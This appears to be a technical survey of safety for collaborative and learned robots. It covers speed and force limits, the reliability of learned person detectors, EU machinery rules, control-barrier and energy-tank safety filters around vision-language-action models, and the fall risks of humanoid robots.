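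Delay matters a lot when a neural network does the sensing. Bricher and Müller built an experimental system that finds people, and in some versions individual body parts, in images from a camera that also measures depth. Its reaction time covers capturing the image, running the network, extracting the distances and slowing the robot. The delay is longest when something changes just after the camera captures an image, because most of these steps then have to run twice. Bricher and Müller estimated the maximum delay by measuring each network for 300 seconds. A certified system would need a stronger guarantee, since the slowest case may not occur in that time.

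No allowance covers a person the system fails to detect. The controller compares the protective distance with the measured distance to the nearest person, and if the network reports an empty room, the controller has no measured distance to use. Raising the allowance for position error from 8 centimetres to 3 metres would make no difference. In the formal condition, a designer can widen the set *C* of states compatible with a reading to include people standing slightly nearer than measured, but when the system misses a person, the true state is still outside *C*.

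Even routine data cleaning can make a system miss a person. Depth cameras sometimes produce false readings close to zero, so Bricher and Müller's system discards all depth values below a threshold. This filter would also discard readings from a real hand just in front of the lens.

### Sensors that detect only that something is there

Factories usually rely on sensors with a much simpler job. A *safety laser scanner* sweeps a beam across a flat plane, often just above the floor, and times the reflections to find the distance to whatever the beam hits. An engineer draws a protective field around the robot, and the scanner triggers a slowdown or stop when something enters it. Like a light curtain, the scanner doesn't need to identify the object.

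The scanner still works only if the object returns enough light and the air is clear enough for the beam. Weather made outdoor use a separate problem, and TÜV Rheinland's *First-ever Certification of a Safety Laser Scanner for Outdoor Use* describes a scanner that also has to work in fog, rain and snow. Engineers can test for such conditions one at a time, but it is much harder to test every way a person might look to a camera.

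The flat plane also leaves gaps. Machine Design's *Sonair Hits Robotics Milestone with First Certified 3D Ultrasonic Safety Sensor*, an interview with a sensor maker, describes a worker crouching beside a mobile robot. A beam at leg height can miss the worker's head and torso in the robot's path. Someone standing outside the plane can also reach over it, so a low scanner needs a far larger intrusion distance than the 0.2 metres in the earlier example.

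Newer sensors cover a volume but still detect only that something is present. Drives & Controls' *First 3D ToF camera opens up a new dimension in safety* reports that a camera made by the German firm SICK has reached performance level c. The camera measures distance from the travel time of light. Sonair's ultrasonic sensor was certified to level d in June 2026, according to New Equipment Digest's *Sonair's ADAR One Becomes First 3D Sensor Certified for Human-Robot Safety*. Vision Systems Design's *Sensory Robotics Launches UL-Certified 3D Virtual Robot Safety System*, published the same month, describes a system that builds a three-dimensional safety zone around an existing industrial robot.

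A robot that treats every object as a person loses working time. Himmelsbach and colleagues describe driverless carts that bring parts to a robot. The sensors cannot tell a cart from a worker, so the robot slows or stops for each delivery. The researchers propose identifying the carts and letting the robot keep a smaller distance from them, since a collision with a cart would cost only money.

This would save time, but the sensor would have to recognise people, and the robot would keep only the smaller distance from a worker mistaken for a cart. None of the obvious cues reliably distinguishes the two. On a pressure-sensitive floor, a worker puts 25 to 60 kilograms on each foot and a cart puts 50 to 200 kilograms on each wheel, so the ranges overlap. A thermal camera can detect body heat up to 4 metres away, but Himmelsbach and colleagues note that clothing, helmets and masks weaken the signal.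 So a worker in full protective gear is harder to tell from a machine.

### What a robot loses by not seeing

Zanella and colleagues calculated how much slower an arm under force limits must move when it has no information about the people around it. They again used the Franka Emika Panda, without a gripper or load, placed its tip at points on a 5-centimetre grid, and calculated its effective mass in 20 directions at each point. In the best-informed case, the arm's speed limit accounts for its effective mass in the direction of contact, which body part it may hit, and that part's freedom to recoil.

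The table gives their results as speeds. The second column shows the average for the best-informed arm. The third allows for the possibility that the body part is trapped, and the fourth also uses ISO's single approximate value for the mass instead of the calculated one.

| Body region | Best informed (m/s) | May be trapped (m/s) | May be trapped, approximate mass (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
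| Skull and forehead | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Neck | 1.62 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Abdomen | 1.74 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Upper arm and elbow | 1.68 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Lower arm and wrist | 1.69 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Thigh and knee | 1.54 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Lower leg | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.22 |

A robot arm that cannot detect which body part it might hit must move no faster than 0.10 metres per second, the limit for hitting a trapped face. With full information, it could exceed 1.5 metres per second for nine of the twelve body regions. Moving a workpiece half a metre would take five seconds at 0.10 metres per second and a third of a second at 1.5.

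The table omits the hand and chest because their published speeds are higher than ISO's force limits imply. For example, the published speed for a trapped hand is 0.31 metres per second with the approximate mass, but the 140-newton limit gives 0.22. This doesn't affect the overall pattern.

Even perfect perception helps little when a person's head is in a robot arm's path, because the arm is still limited to 0.22 metres per second. The large gains in speed come from knowing that the head is somewhere else.

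A factory can get part of this knowledge without a camera. If the layout keeps heads out of the arm's reach, the face limit no longer applies, and an arm that can hit only forearms may move at 0.34 metres per second instead of 0.10. Removing the fixtures that could trap a forearm raises the limit further. The arm's effective mass can be calculated from its joint angles and the direction of contact, but finding that direction normally takes perception. A controller could instead assume the direction with the greatest effective mass for each posture, but this would lose some of the gain.

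The loss also depends on the arm. Lucci and colleagues ran their experiments on ABB's light two-armed YuMi and found that it already met the force limits at full speed. They had to cut the limits to a tenth of their real values before the robot needed to slow down. An arm like that can't work any faster by seeing people, but it is too light for many jobs.

Measured time savings are much smaller than you would expect from the speed limits. Bricher and Müller report that their system cut cycle time by up to 15% compared with conventional safety technology, in a screwdriving task with few participants. Himmelsbach and colleagues cite a sorting task that finished 10% sooner when safety zones changed size with the speeds of the robot and the person. A robot spends part of each cycle gripping, fastening or waiting, and faster travel doesn't shorten those steps. These trials also compared perception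 with existing safety systems, which may already let the robot move faster than the worst-case limit of 0.10 metres per second.

### Letting perception raise the limit

Zanella and colleagues regard a fixed worst-case limit as safe but wasteful. They conclude that future robots should combine real-time perception with energy limits, so that the permitted speed adapts to the situation. Himmelsbach and colleagues add that low efficiency makes companies less willing to adopt collaborative robots.

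The objection is that such a system is again vulnerable to the failure the fixed cap was meant to survive. This is easy to calculate with the combined rule that Lucci and colleagues propose, which sets the speed limit to the measured distance divided by the stopping time, plus the speed that force limiting would permit at contact. As the distance falls to zero, only the second term remains, so an arm that measures distance correctly slows to a permitted impact speed.

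The example robot arm has an effective mass of 14 kilograms and takes half a second to stop. The force limit for a person's trapped upper arm allows a speed of 0.23 metres per second. The combined rule allows 2.23 metres per second if the camera places the person a metre away. If the person's arm is actually in the robot's path, the collision formula gives a peak force of about 1,450 newtons, nearly ten times the limit of 150 newtons. Under the fixed cap, the same camera error would not have changed the force.

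How reliable the detector must be depends on how often workers reach into the arm's path and how often a miss leads to a dangerous contact. Suppose a worker reaches in ten times an hour and every miss leads to a dangerous contact. To keep such contacts below one per million hours, the upper limit for performance level d, the detector could miss only one reach in ten million. If only one miss in a thousand led to a dangerous contact, it could miss one reach in ten thousand. Performance levels weren't designed to count this kind of error, but the comparison gives a rough idea of the reliability needed. Zanella and colleagues cite the "limited maturity and reliability" of current technology as one reason why most factories don't adapt limits in this way.

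In the Machine Design interview, Sonair's representative advises designers to "think in layers, not in one fused brain", keeping the certified safety channel independent of AI perception so that an AI failure cannot disable it. Sonair has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells sensors for that channel, but the engineering argument holds regardless.

The important choice is whether a learned detector may raise the robot's speed or only lower it. If the arm has a fixed limit of 0.3 metres per second, the detector can safely slow the arm to 0.1 when it detects a face, because the fixed limit still applies if it misses one. If the detector can raise the speed to 1.5 when it detects nobody, people's safety depends on the detector being right. Only the second arrangement recovers most of the speed lost to the fixed limit. A presence sensor can raise the speed at less risk, because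 it only has to detect that the area is not empty. For most factories today, a presence sensor seems the better choice, at least until someone can show that a learned detector misses people rarely enough.

### Rules on learned safety components in late 2026

EU law will soon treat learned safety components as a separate category. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, confirmed that date in August 2026.

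The first part of the Regulation's list of higher-risk products includes safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". It also covers machines with such systems built in, but only with respect to those systems. An outside body must assess everything in this part, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. Ordinary devices that detect people, such as laser scanners, are in the second part, which has different assessment procedures.

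The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Most neural networks in commercial products stop learning before sale, so a manufacturer might argue that the term doesn't cover them. But a network that is no longer learning can miss a person as easily as one that still is, so the reason for an outside assessment applies to both.

The Regulation also requires something close to an action-space limit for machines with self-evolving behaviour, whose control systems must not cause actions beyond the machine's "defined task and movement space". The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions during the risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during learning. A learned policy may therefore change how an arm moves within its boundaries, but not the boundaries themselves if that could hurt someone.

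The wording gives manufacturers a reason to keep learned components out of safety functions. If a learned policy chooses the robot's movements but a separate cap limits its speed, the cap performs the safety function and the policy arguably doesn't. A learned detector does perform a safety function if the robot is allowed to move faster based on its output.

Requirements specific to AI will take longer. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July 2026, the AI Act's technical rules for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must write equivalent rules into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until standards for AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers may rely on those adopted under the AI Act. EUROGIP notes that the general safety requirements for machinery apply in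 full in the meantime.

The amending law also narrows the AI Act's definition of a safety component to exclude systems intended solely for purposes such as performance optimisation. Describing a body-part detector as a productivity tool would be hard to defend if contact forces stayed within their limits only when the detector worked. Manufacturers could still be tempted to describe it that way because it makes the robot faster.

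International standards are also incomplete. ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers both AI inside safety functions and conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, but it offers guidance and sets no requirements. Part 1 of its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will set requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* lists Part 1 as a project begun in February 2025. The scope again includes both arrangements, so a future standard could support a learned person detector as well as a fixed cap around a learned controller.

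At least one manufacturer has nevertheless obtained a certificate for a learned detector. Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) announced a camera sensor that uses AI to detect people near industrial machinery and stop the machine. The company describes it as the first of its kind, with certification to *safety integrity level* (SIL) 1, the lowest level on a related scale for safety functions. SIL 1 failure rates correspond to performance levels b and c, but an industrial robot's protective stop needs level d by default, so the sensor could not normally provide that stop on its own.

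Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute developing its own AI person detector, is more cautious. It says in a white paper that technical and legal challenges still keep AI out of safety-critical environments. For its development process, the institute borrows a machine-learning safety lifecycle from ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for road vehicles.

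## Safety filters around learned robot arms

The force and speed limits described so far apply to a robot arm whether an engineer or a neural network chooses its movements. An engineer's program usually repeats the same path, so a technician can measure the contact forces along it, but a network may choose a new path. Researchers therefore put a safety filter between the network and the motors to correct a movement before the arm carries it out. Some filters calculate their limit from a camera's picture, so they don't protect a hand that the camera misses. Others still protect the hand because they use only the arm's own speed or energy.

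### Turning pictures and instructions into movements

A *vision-language-action model* takes in camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the banana in the bowl", and outputs a short sequence of movements for a robot. Each movement consists of a small shift and rotation of the gripper and a command to open or close it. Developers build such a model by extending a vision-language model to generate movements too, according to *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

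Wilkinson and colleagues trained such a model, a version of π0.5, on 430 demonstrations in which a person steered the arm by remote control to put a banana in a bowl on an otherwise clear table. When the researchers put other objects on the table, the arm still moved the banana to the bowl but hit several of the added objects. The model has no representation of free space, and its training did not penalise collisions. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, found the same problem on a larger scale in simulation. When π0.5 worked near objects unrelated to its task, it completed 63% of the trials and disturbed an unrelated object in 66%.

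Developers can train a model on demonstrations that avoid collisions, but this works only for hazards that resemble those in the demonstrations. They can also add a warning to the instruction, but *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) reports that such warnings can have little effect on the model's movements. A separate filter avoids both problems because it acts on the commands the model sends to the arm. It needs no retraining when the model changes, and an operator can give it a new constraint during deployment.

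### The barrier condition

Most of these filters use a *control barrier function*, *h*(*x*), which measures the safety margin in state *x*. The state includes the arm's position and whatever else matters for safety. The margin is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. For an arm near a glass, *h* could be the distance between the gripper and the glass.

The filter permits only commands that satisfy

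d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*,

where α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. When the margin is large, it may shrink quickly. As it gets smaller it has to shrink more slowly, and at zero it may not shrink at all. An arm that obeys the condition from a safe starting point always keeps a margin of at least *h*(0)e^(−α*t*), which never falls below zero.

Agarwal sets α to 10 per second, so a gripper 10 centimetres from the glass may approach it at up to 1 metre per second. At 1 centimetre, the limit is 0.1 metres per second.

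The policy's command may break this condition, so the filter looks for the closest command that satisfies it. Writing *u* for the command and *u*₀ for the policy's proposal, the filter solves

minimise ‖*u* − *u*₀‖² subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*.

Suppose the gripper is 1 centimetre from the glass and the policy commands 0.4 metres per second towards it and 0.2 metres per second sideways. The filter cuts the speed towards the glass to 0.1 metres per second and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. A real filter has one inequality for each guarded part of the arm and each obstacle, but the problem is still easy to solve. Agarwal's version takes about 2 milliseconds on a laptop processor.

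The guarantee is a mathematical proof that depends on several premises. The arm has to start in a safe state and carry out commands as the model of its motion predicts. At least one permitted command also has to exist, and there may be none if something moves towards the arm faster than the arm can retreat. Most importantly for people nearby, *h* has to describe the real situation.

### Margins built from the scene

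Wilkinson and colleagues build *h* from a map of the space around the arm. Two laser scanners and two stereo cameras detect which 1-centimetre cells are occupied. The software solves Poisson's equation, which also describes the shape of a stretched sheet under pressure. The solution is zero on the surfaces of obstacles and rises smoothly in the free space between them, so the filter can calculate which direction increases the margin at each point. It checks this margin at sample points all over the arm and over any object in the gripper. The map updates 40 times a second and the filter runs 150 times a second.

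If the safety filter made the arm avoid every object, the arm could never pick anything up. An object detector therefore draws boxes around the banana and the bowl, and the software erases everything inside them from the map of obstacles. A person's hand reaching for the same banana could also fall inside the box, and the filter would then let the arm move into the hand.

Park and colleagues identify the arm's target from inside the policy, π0.5. An *attention head* is a part of the network that assigns weights to regions of the image, and one head in π0.5 reliably gives the most weight to the object the arm is about to reach. The filter exempts that object and treats all the others as obstacles, each enclosed in an ellipsoid. If no object clearly gets the most weight, the filter exempts none. The filter covers only the gripper, so the elbow can still hit something.

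Agarwal's filter covers the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids, but it guards against only one hazard. A vision-language model identifies the hazard at the start of a trial, a detector locates it, and the software follows it by tracking small patches of the image.

All three groups tested their filters on π0.5 in versions of SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tasks with obstacles. The table gives average results with and without each filter. Safe completion means finishing the task without a collision.

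| Filter | Obstacles | Collisions, without → with | Safe completion, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilkinson and colleagues | still | 77% → 9% | 18% → 52% |
| Park and colleagues | moving | 76% → 27% | 21% → 56% |
| Agarwal | mostly moving | 66% → 27% | 29% → 50% |

The rows don't show which filter is best, because the obstacles and the rules for counting collisions differ. Agarwal counts any disturbance of the hazard by more than a millimetre. If only contact between the robot and the hazard counts, the filter reduces the collision rate from 54% to 13%. Wilkinson and colleagues' figures come from simulated perception without noise, and the simulator also identified the obstacles.

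These are large improvements, but the arm finished its task without a collision only about half the time. Filtering can also keep the arm from finishing its task. In the group of trials where the target object varied, the filter from Wilkinson and colleagues lowered completion from 50% to 39%, partly because the policy kept directing the arm to grasp objects that the filter would not let it touch. Completion without a collision still rose from 21% to 38%. On a small physical arm, Agarwal's filter reduced the number of trials in which the arm touched the hazard from 11 to 3 out of 16, while completed tasks fell from 13 to 11.

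### What happens when the estimated scene is wrong

A filter of this kind keeps the arm away from where its software locates obstacles. Park and colleagues showed the effect of outdated locations using a comparison filter that received the obstacle's exact position at the start of each trial and never updated it. The filter reduced collisions from 82% to 21% when obstacles were still, but only from 76% to 71% when they moved, because it kept the gripper away from the obstacle's starting position.

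Smaller errors weaken the protection gradually. Agarwal deliberately shifted the estimated position of a still hazard and measured how much of the reduction in collisions remained. With an error of 2.5 centimetres, 92% of the reduction remained, and with 5 centimetres, 73%. When the hazard itself moved 5 centimetres while the estimate stayed fixed, only 28% remained.

Filters can also fail for reasons other than measurement error. In 6 of 624 trials, the vision-language model gave the hazard a plausible but wrong name, so Agarwal's filter guarded a different object. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that no filter of this type can protect against an obstacle that the sensors never observe.

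Even when Agarwal's filter was given the hazard's exact shape and motion, collisions still occurred in 18% of trials in one of the moving-hazard tests. The filter only approximates how the forearm moves when the gripper does, and if no command is permitted, the prototype carries out the policy's original command. In that case, Park and colleagues' filter stops the arm, which seems clearly better for an arm bolted to a bench, since standing still is normally its safe state.

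### A camera error of 20 centimetres

The two kinds of limit respond differently to a bad measurement. If an arm moves towards a person at *v* = 1 metre per second and can brake at *b* = 5 metres per second squared, its stopping distance is *v*²/(2*b*) = 1²/(2 × 5) = 0.1 metres. A scene filter that lets the arm brake as late as possible starts braking when the measured distance falls to 0.1 metres.

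If the camera overestimates the distance by 0.2 metres, the measured distance is still 0.2 metres when the arm touches the person. The filter has not started to brake, so the arm hits the person at full speed. The table compares this filter with a fixed speed cap of 0.15 metres per second that uses no camera.

| Error in the measured distance | Impact speed with the scene filter (m/s) | Greatest impact speed with the fixed cap (m/s) |
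|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.02 m too far | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 0.05 m too far | 0.71 | 0.15 |
| 0.10 m or more too far | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| Person not detected | 1.00 | 0.15 |

When the measurements are accurate, the scene filter is better because it prevents contact altogether. But a measurement error of just over 2 millimetres is enough to allow an impact faster than the cap would permit. If a Panda arm hits a person's face, the collision formula gives a peak force of about 430 newtons at 1 metre per second and 64 newtons at 0.15 metres per second, and the limit is 65 newtons. The drawback of the cap is again that the arm moves slowly.

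### Margins built from the arm's own energy

The barrier method works just as well with quantities that the arm can measure in itself. Let *K* be the arm's kinetic energy and *E*ₘₐₓ the most it may have. The margin is then *h* = *E*ₘₐₓ − *K*, and the barrier condition becomes

d*K*/d*t* ≤ α(*E*ₘₐₓ − *K*).

If we ignore gravity and friction, the left side is the mechanical power of the motors. The filter therefore limits how fast the motors may add energy, and the limit tightens as the energy approaches its maximum. The filter needs only the joint angles, the joint speeds and a model of the arm's masses.

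For a Panda arm that might hit a trapped face, *E*ₘₐₓ is about 0.028 joules. At 0.08 metres per second, the arm already has 0.018 joules of kinetic energy. With α at 10 per second, the motors may then add up to 0.1 watts, a forward push of 1.3 newtons at that speed. At 0.10 metres per second, the arm reaches *E*ₘₐₓ, and the motors may hold the speed or brake but not accelerate.

*Limiting Kinetic Energy through Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tests a filter of this type on a real robot. The filter needs no information about the controller that proposes the movements, so a learned policy can be a black box. It leaves commands unchanged unless they would break the limit. The paper's proposed next step is to limit only the energy that the arm could transfer in directions where people are present. This would let the arm move faster, but the filter would need people's locations.

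A filter with an energy term can still depend on perception. Singletary, Kolathaya and Ames (2020), in *Safety-Critical Kinematic Control of Robotic Systems*, combine kinetic energy and the distance to an obstacle in one safety margin. They tested it in simulation on a six-jointed arm and on a cart that balances a pole. The combined margin handles the arm's momentum better than distance alone, but the filter still has to be given the obstacle's position.

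Like the speed cap, a pure energy limit is wrong if the payload setting is wrong, and you can ask a vision-language-action model to pick up almost anything. Suppose the Panda lifts a 3-kilogram jug while the filter is set for an empty gripper. The true energy at the limit is then about 1.5 times the calculated value, and the force on a trapped face is 81 newtons instead of 65. Designers can avoid this error by always setting the payload to the heaviest load the gripper can hold, but this makes the arm even slower.

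### Energy tanks

An *energy tank* is a software counter that limits how much energy the controller can deliver to the arm. The counter starts at a set value, and the software subtracts all the energy that the controller delivers. When it reaches zero, the controller can't deliver any more. In the basic version, as Zanella and colleagues explain in their review, the starting value is the most energy that the controller can ever pass to the robot and its surroundings. If a designer sets that value below the energy that could hurt someone, the limit works without a camera.

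But ordinary work uses up the energy in the tank. If the arm has to overcome 2 newtons of friction, it uses 0.028 joules in 14 millimetres. Many designs therefore refill the tank with energy that the controller removes from the arm by damping its motion. With refilling, the starting energy can no longer simply equal the safe limit. One design in the review subtracts the energy stored in the controller's virtual springs, since this can also end up in the arm's motion.

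Control engineers originally introduced these tanks to prove that a robot is *passive*, meaning that it can't generate unlimited energy on its own. A passive robot remains stable in contact with any passive environment. The proof works with any finite amount of starting energy in the tank, even a million joules, but the tank protects people only if it holds little energy. Zanella and colleagues warn against treating the proof as evidence of safety, because a passive robot may still release a dangerous amount of energy in an instant.

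The rate of energy release matters too, so some designs add a valve that limits power. Combining the energy and power limits is difficult. One recent design in the review can't strictly enforce chosen maximums for both at the same time, which makes it hard to check against the contact limits of ISO/TS 15066.

Energy tanks suit reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error, because their limit doesn't depend on the policy behaving well. Early in training, a policy may issue almost any command. Zanella, Palli and colleagues (2023) combined the two in simulation in *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics*. According to the later review, an agent can learn its task while staying under a chosen energy threshold, and the limit can hold both during and after training. Simulation leaves out much of what would make this hard on a real arm, such as unmodelled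 friction.

### Allowing for a known error

A *measurement-robust* barrier uses the camera's estimate of the state but allows for error in it. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) starts from the largest error the perception system can make. The filter permits a command only if the barrier condition would hold for every state within that error of the estimate. In practice, this adds a safety margin to the condition. The optimisation changes form slightly but stays convex, so standard software can still solve it quickly.

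In the camera example, this works like the allowance for position error in separation monitoring. If the camera can be wrong by up to 0.2 metres, the arm starts braking when the measured distance to the person is 0.3 metres, and it stops in time for any error up to that bound. It can move at 1 metre per second whenever nothing is near. If the error is 0.25 metres, however, the arm hits the person at 0.71 metres per second. If the camera doesn't detect the person at all, the arm hits them at 1 metre per second, as before.

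The method therefore depends on the error bound. Dean and colleagues show how to derive one for a learned model from the density of its training data. The sparser the data, the larger the bound and the further away the arm has to keep. The bound also assumes that the camera image depends on the state as it did during data collection, an assumption that a new glove or a dirty lens can violate.

Test results are a poor substitute for an error bound. Agarwal's hazard positions had a median error of 2.1 centimetres for still hazards, but half the errors were larger. In the six trials with the wrong name, the error was the whole distance between two objects. A measurement-robust barrier is probably most useful for a depth sensor whose accuracy the manufacturer specifies, combined with a fixed speed cap for everything the specification leaves out.

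Another option is to keep the arm where its policy's vision works well. *To Do or Not to Do* (Ahmed, Akash and Begum, 2026) defines a margin that is positive only where the goal is in the camera's view and the policy's own vision network can recognise it. A filter steers the arm back when it nears the edge of that region. On a real robot, one policy's success rate on an uncluttered task rose from 55–62% to about 86%. "Safe" here means that the policy can do its task. The margin doesn't account for a hand in the arm's path, so the filter makes accidents less likely but doesn't limit their severity.

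### How a robot-model developer arranges the layers

These methods can work together, and developers of robot models recommend combining them. Google DeepMind's model card for *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), its newest small robot model, describes three layers. A reasoning model judges whether a task makes sense and is safe. Low-level controllers handle collision-free motion, balance and force. Below these, the robot needs safety functions specific to its hardware.

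The card recommends this arrangement to the robot's builder but doesn't give a speed, force or energy limit. It says the developers tracked collision rates but doesn't report them. Leaving the limits to the builder is reasonable, because the same model can run on arms of very different weight, and the limit depends on the arm. But it also makes the builder solely responsible for protection against a hard blow.

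The reasoning model can also detect people nearby and bring the robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close, according to Parada (2026) in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. She calls this a key requirement in collaborative safety standards. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) adds that the robot resumes work only once the area is clear. This resembles speed and separation monitoring, but the industrial version needs a sensor with a known failure rate. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, an undated page about the earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5, describes a similar feature as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

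Such a stop is still worth adding, provided the builder doesn't raise the arm's fixed speed cap because of it. The speed or energy limit has to act last, on the command that the scene filter has already changed, because a scene filter can speed an arm up, for example to dodge a ball. Wilkinson and colleagues note that a fast obstacle may call for movements beyond the arm's velocity limits. If the ball is really a reflection, the arm could swing into a person on the other side while trying to avoid it. The limit also has to be a proper safety function, because a filter running on an ordinary laptop would not count in the contact measurements that DGUV prescribes.

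### Gentle actions that still do harm

A robot arm can poison someone without colliding with anything or exceeding any limit on force or energy, for example by pouring cleaning fluid into a drinking glass at a tenth of a metre per second. This is a serious objection to relying on physical limits for robots that follow open-ended instructions. A general-purpose arm in a kitchen has many more opportunities to do this kind of harm than an arm that moves parts between two trays.

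Such harm is hard to express as a margin. Tabbara and colleagues list spilling a liquid, destabilising a stack and putting something heavy on a fragile surface, none of which is easy to measure as a distance. The harm also depends on context. Ahmed and colleagues point out that a spill is a serious hazard in an older person's home but may matter less in a factory.

*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often general-purpose AI models cause harm when they control a robot arm. The benchmark has 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a physical robot. In one task, the user asks the arm to put the item on the left into the water, and the item is a phone. In another, a cat jumps into a laundry basket just as the arm is about to lower a dumbbell into it. Across six leading models, the harm rate ranged from 9% to 77%, including potential harm such as carrying a knife over someone's hand.

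Zhu and colleagues use a separate model to make three kinds of safety checks. The first looks at the instruction before the arm starts, the second at each proposed action, and the third at steps that are hard to reverse, such as pouring or opening the gripper. Each check produces a safety score between 0 and 1 from the current camera images and a written safety policy, and the system blocks anything that doesn't score above a threshold. A general-purpose model took about 20 seconds per check, which was too slow for tasks that need ten or more checks, so they switched to faster models that output only a score or a choice. The checks reduced harm for all six controlling models, and four of those models caused no harm on the physical robot, though that test covered only 13 tasks.

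Tabbara and colleagues instead train the filter itself to accept constraints in ordinary language. A learned component estimates whether a proposed action will eventually break the stated constraint, and the filter replaces the action if its estimated safety is too low. In their experiments, the filter reduced violations and partly generalized to constraints absent from its training.

Both methods address harm that force limits cannot, but both depend on perception. Water and a clear solvent look the same to a camera, so an image-based check cannot tell them apart. The checks also use the same cameras and safety policy as the controlling model, so a misleading label could fool both. Engineers who design redundant channels call this a common cause of failure. A semantic check is therefore useful in addition to a force or energy limit, but is a poor replacement for one.

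Some of this harm can be prevented without relying on perception. The arm can't pour cleaning fluid that is kept out of its reach, whatever the model outputs. A cup with a tight lid won't soak a power strip, even if the arm carries it directly over the strip. Machinery engineers would try such changes to the workplace and equipment first anyway. But these changes work only for hazards that someone has thought of, and each one removes something the robot could otherwise do.

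## Humanoid robots, which fall when the power is cut

Keeping cleaning fluid out of a robot arm's reach works because the arm is bolted to a bench, but a humanoid robot can walk to the cupboard where the fluid is kept. It can also fall over, because its motors have to make constant small corrections to keep it balanced on two legs. ISO uses the term *actively controlled stability* for robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The safe state of a bench-mounted arm is standing still without drive power, but a humanoid on its feet has no equivalent, so its emergency stop can make it fall.

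### The energy of a fall

A 60-kilogram humanoid whose centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor has a potential energy of *mgh* = 60 × 9.81 × 0.9, or about 530 joules. The contact limit for a trapped face allows about 0.03 joules. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the limit counts only energy stored in the person's tissue, while much of the fall's total energy would go into the floor and the robot's own structure. How much reaches a person depends on where they are.

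For a rough estimate, treat the robot as a stiff, uniform pole of length *L* = 1.8 metres that pivots at its feet. If it starts to topple from rest at an angle θ₀, its rate of rotation ω at angle θ is given by

ω² = (3*g*/*L*)(cos θ₀ − cos θ).

If the power fails when the robot is leaning 5 degrees forward, it takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the floor. After roughly 0.9 seconds it has tilted to 30 degrees, and a point 1.5 metres up the pole is moving at 2.2 metres per second. That point is now 1.3 metres above the floor and 0.75 metres in front of the feet, where it could hit a standing person's chest. Its effective mass is about 29 kilograms. With ISO/TS 15066's values for the chest, the collision formula gives a peak force of about 1,400 newtons, five times the limit for a brief impact. The formula's simple spring is not accurate at such high loads, so this force is only a rough estimate.

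The danger continues after the impact. The robot weighs 589 newtons, and the sustained limit for the chest is 140 newtons. A quarter of the robot's weight resting on someone's chest would exceed that limit, even if the robot came down gently.

### Why the legs can't be slow and weak

A factory can make an arm safer by choosing small motors and a low speed, but a humanoid's legs have to be strong enough to carry it. The 60-kilogram robot stands on one foot at every step, and that leg has to push down with 589 newtons. This is more than twice the highest sustained force limit for any body region in ISO's table, so the legs cannot meet the 50-newton condition for Class I arms.

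The legs also have to be fast. In the simplest model of balance, the robot is a mass at height *h* above a foot that touches the floor at a single point. If a shove sets the mass moving at speed *v*, and the robot puts its other foot down *t* seconds later, it can come to rest over that foot only if the foot lands at a distance

*d* = (*v*/ω₀)e^(ω₀*t*), where ω₀ = √(*g*/*h*),

from the original one. For a shove of 0.5 metres per second and a step that takes 0.3 seconds, *d* is 0.41 metres. The foot therefore has to average about 1.4 metres per second. With a speed cap of 0.15 metres per second, it would cover less than 5 centimetres in that time, and the robot would fall. A real foot has some length, so the robot can absorb a gentle push by shifting its weight towards the toes, but a hard shove still calls for a quick step.

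A cap on walking speed is easier to impose, but the robot would have to walk very slowly. If all 60 kilograms of the robot count as effective mass, the collision formula allows a walking speed of 0.36 metres per second against a chest that can recoil and 0.11 against one trapped by a wall. The second speed is less than a tenth of the 1.6 metres per second that designers assume for people.

### People in places nobody planned for

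The designer of a bench-mounted arm can often keep heads out of its reach, which removes the strictest limit. A humanoid may walk up to a worker kneeling to tie a shoelace, or meet a child on a staircase. Its hands can reach a face in almost any of these situations, and a wall, a shelf or the floor can trap the person. The set *W* of world states is therefore much larger for a humanoid than for the arm.

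Position monitoring is also harder on a robot that walks. A fixed arm needs only its joint angles, but a humanoid's location in a building cannot be determined from its joint angles. If the floor is level, it can estimate how high its hand is above the floor from its joint angles, a tilt sensor and the contact of its feet. To stay out of a corridor, it needs a barrier or some way of locating itself, usually with cameras or laser scanners.

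### Standards still in draft

Existing robot standards do not fully cover humanoid robots. According to ISO's proposal for a new standard, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and ISO 13482 does not address robots in industrial environments.

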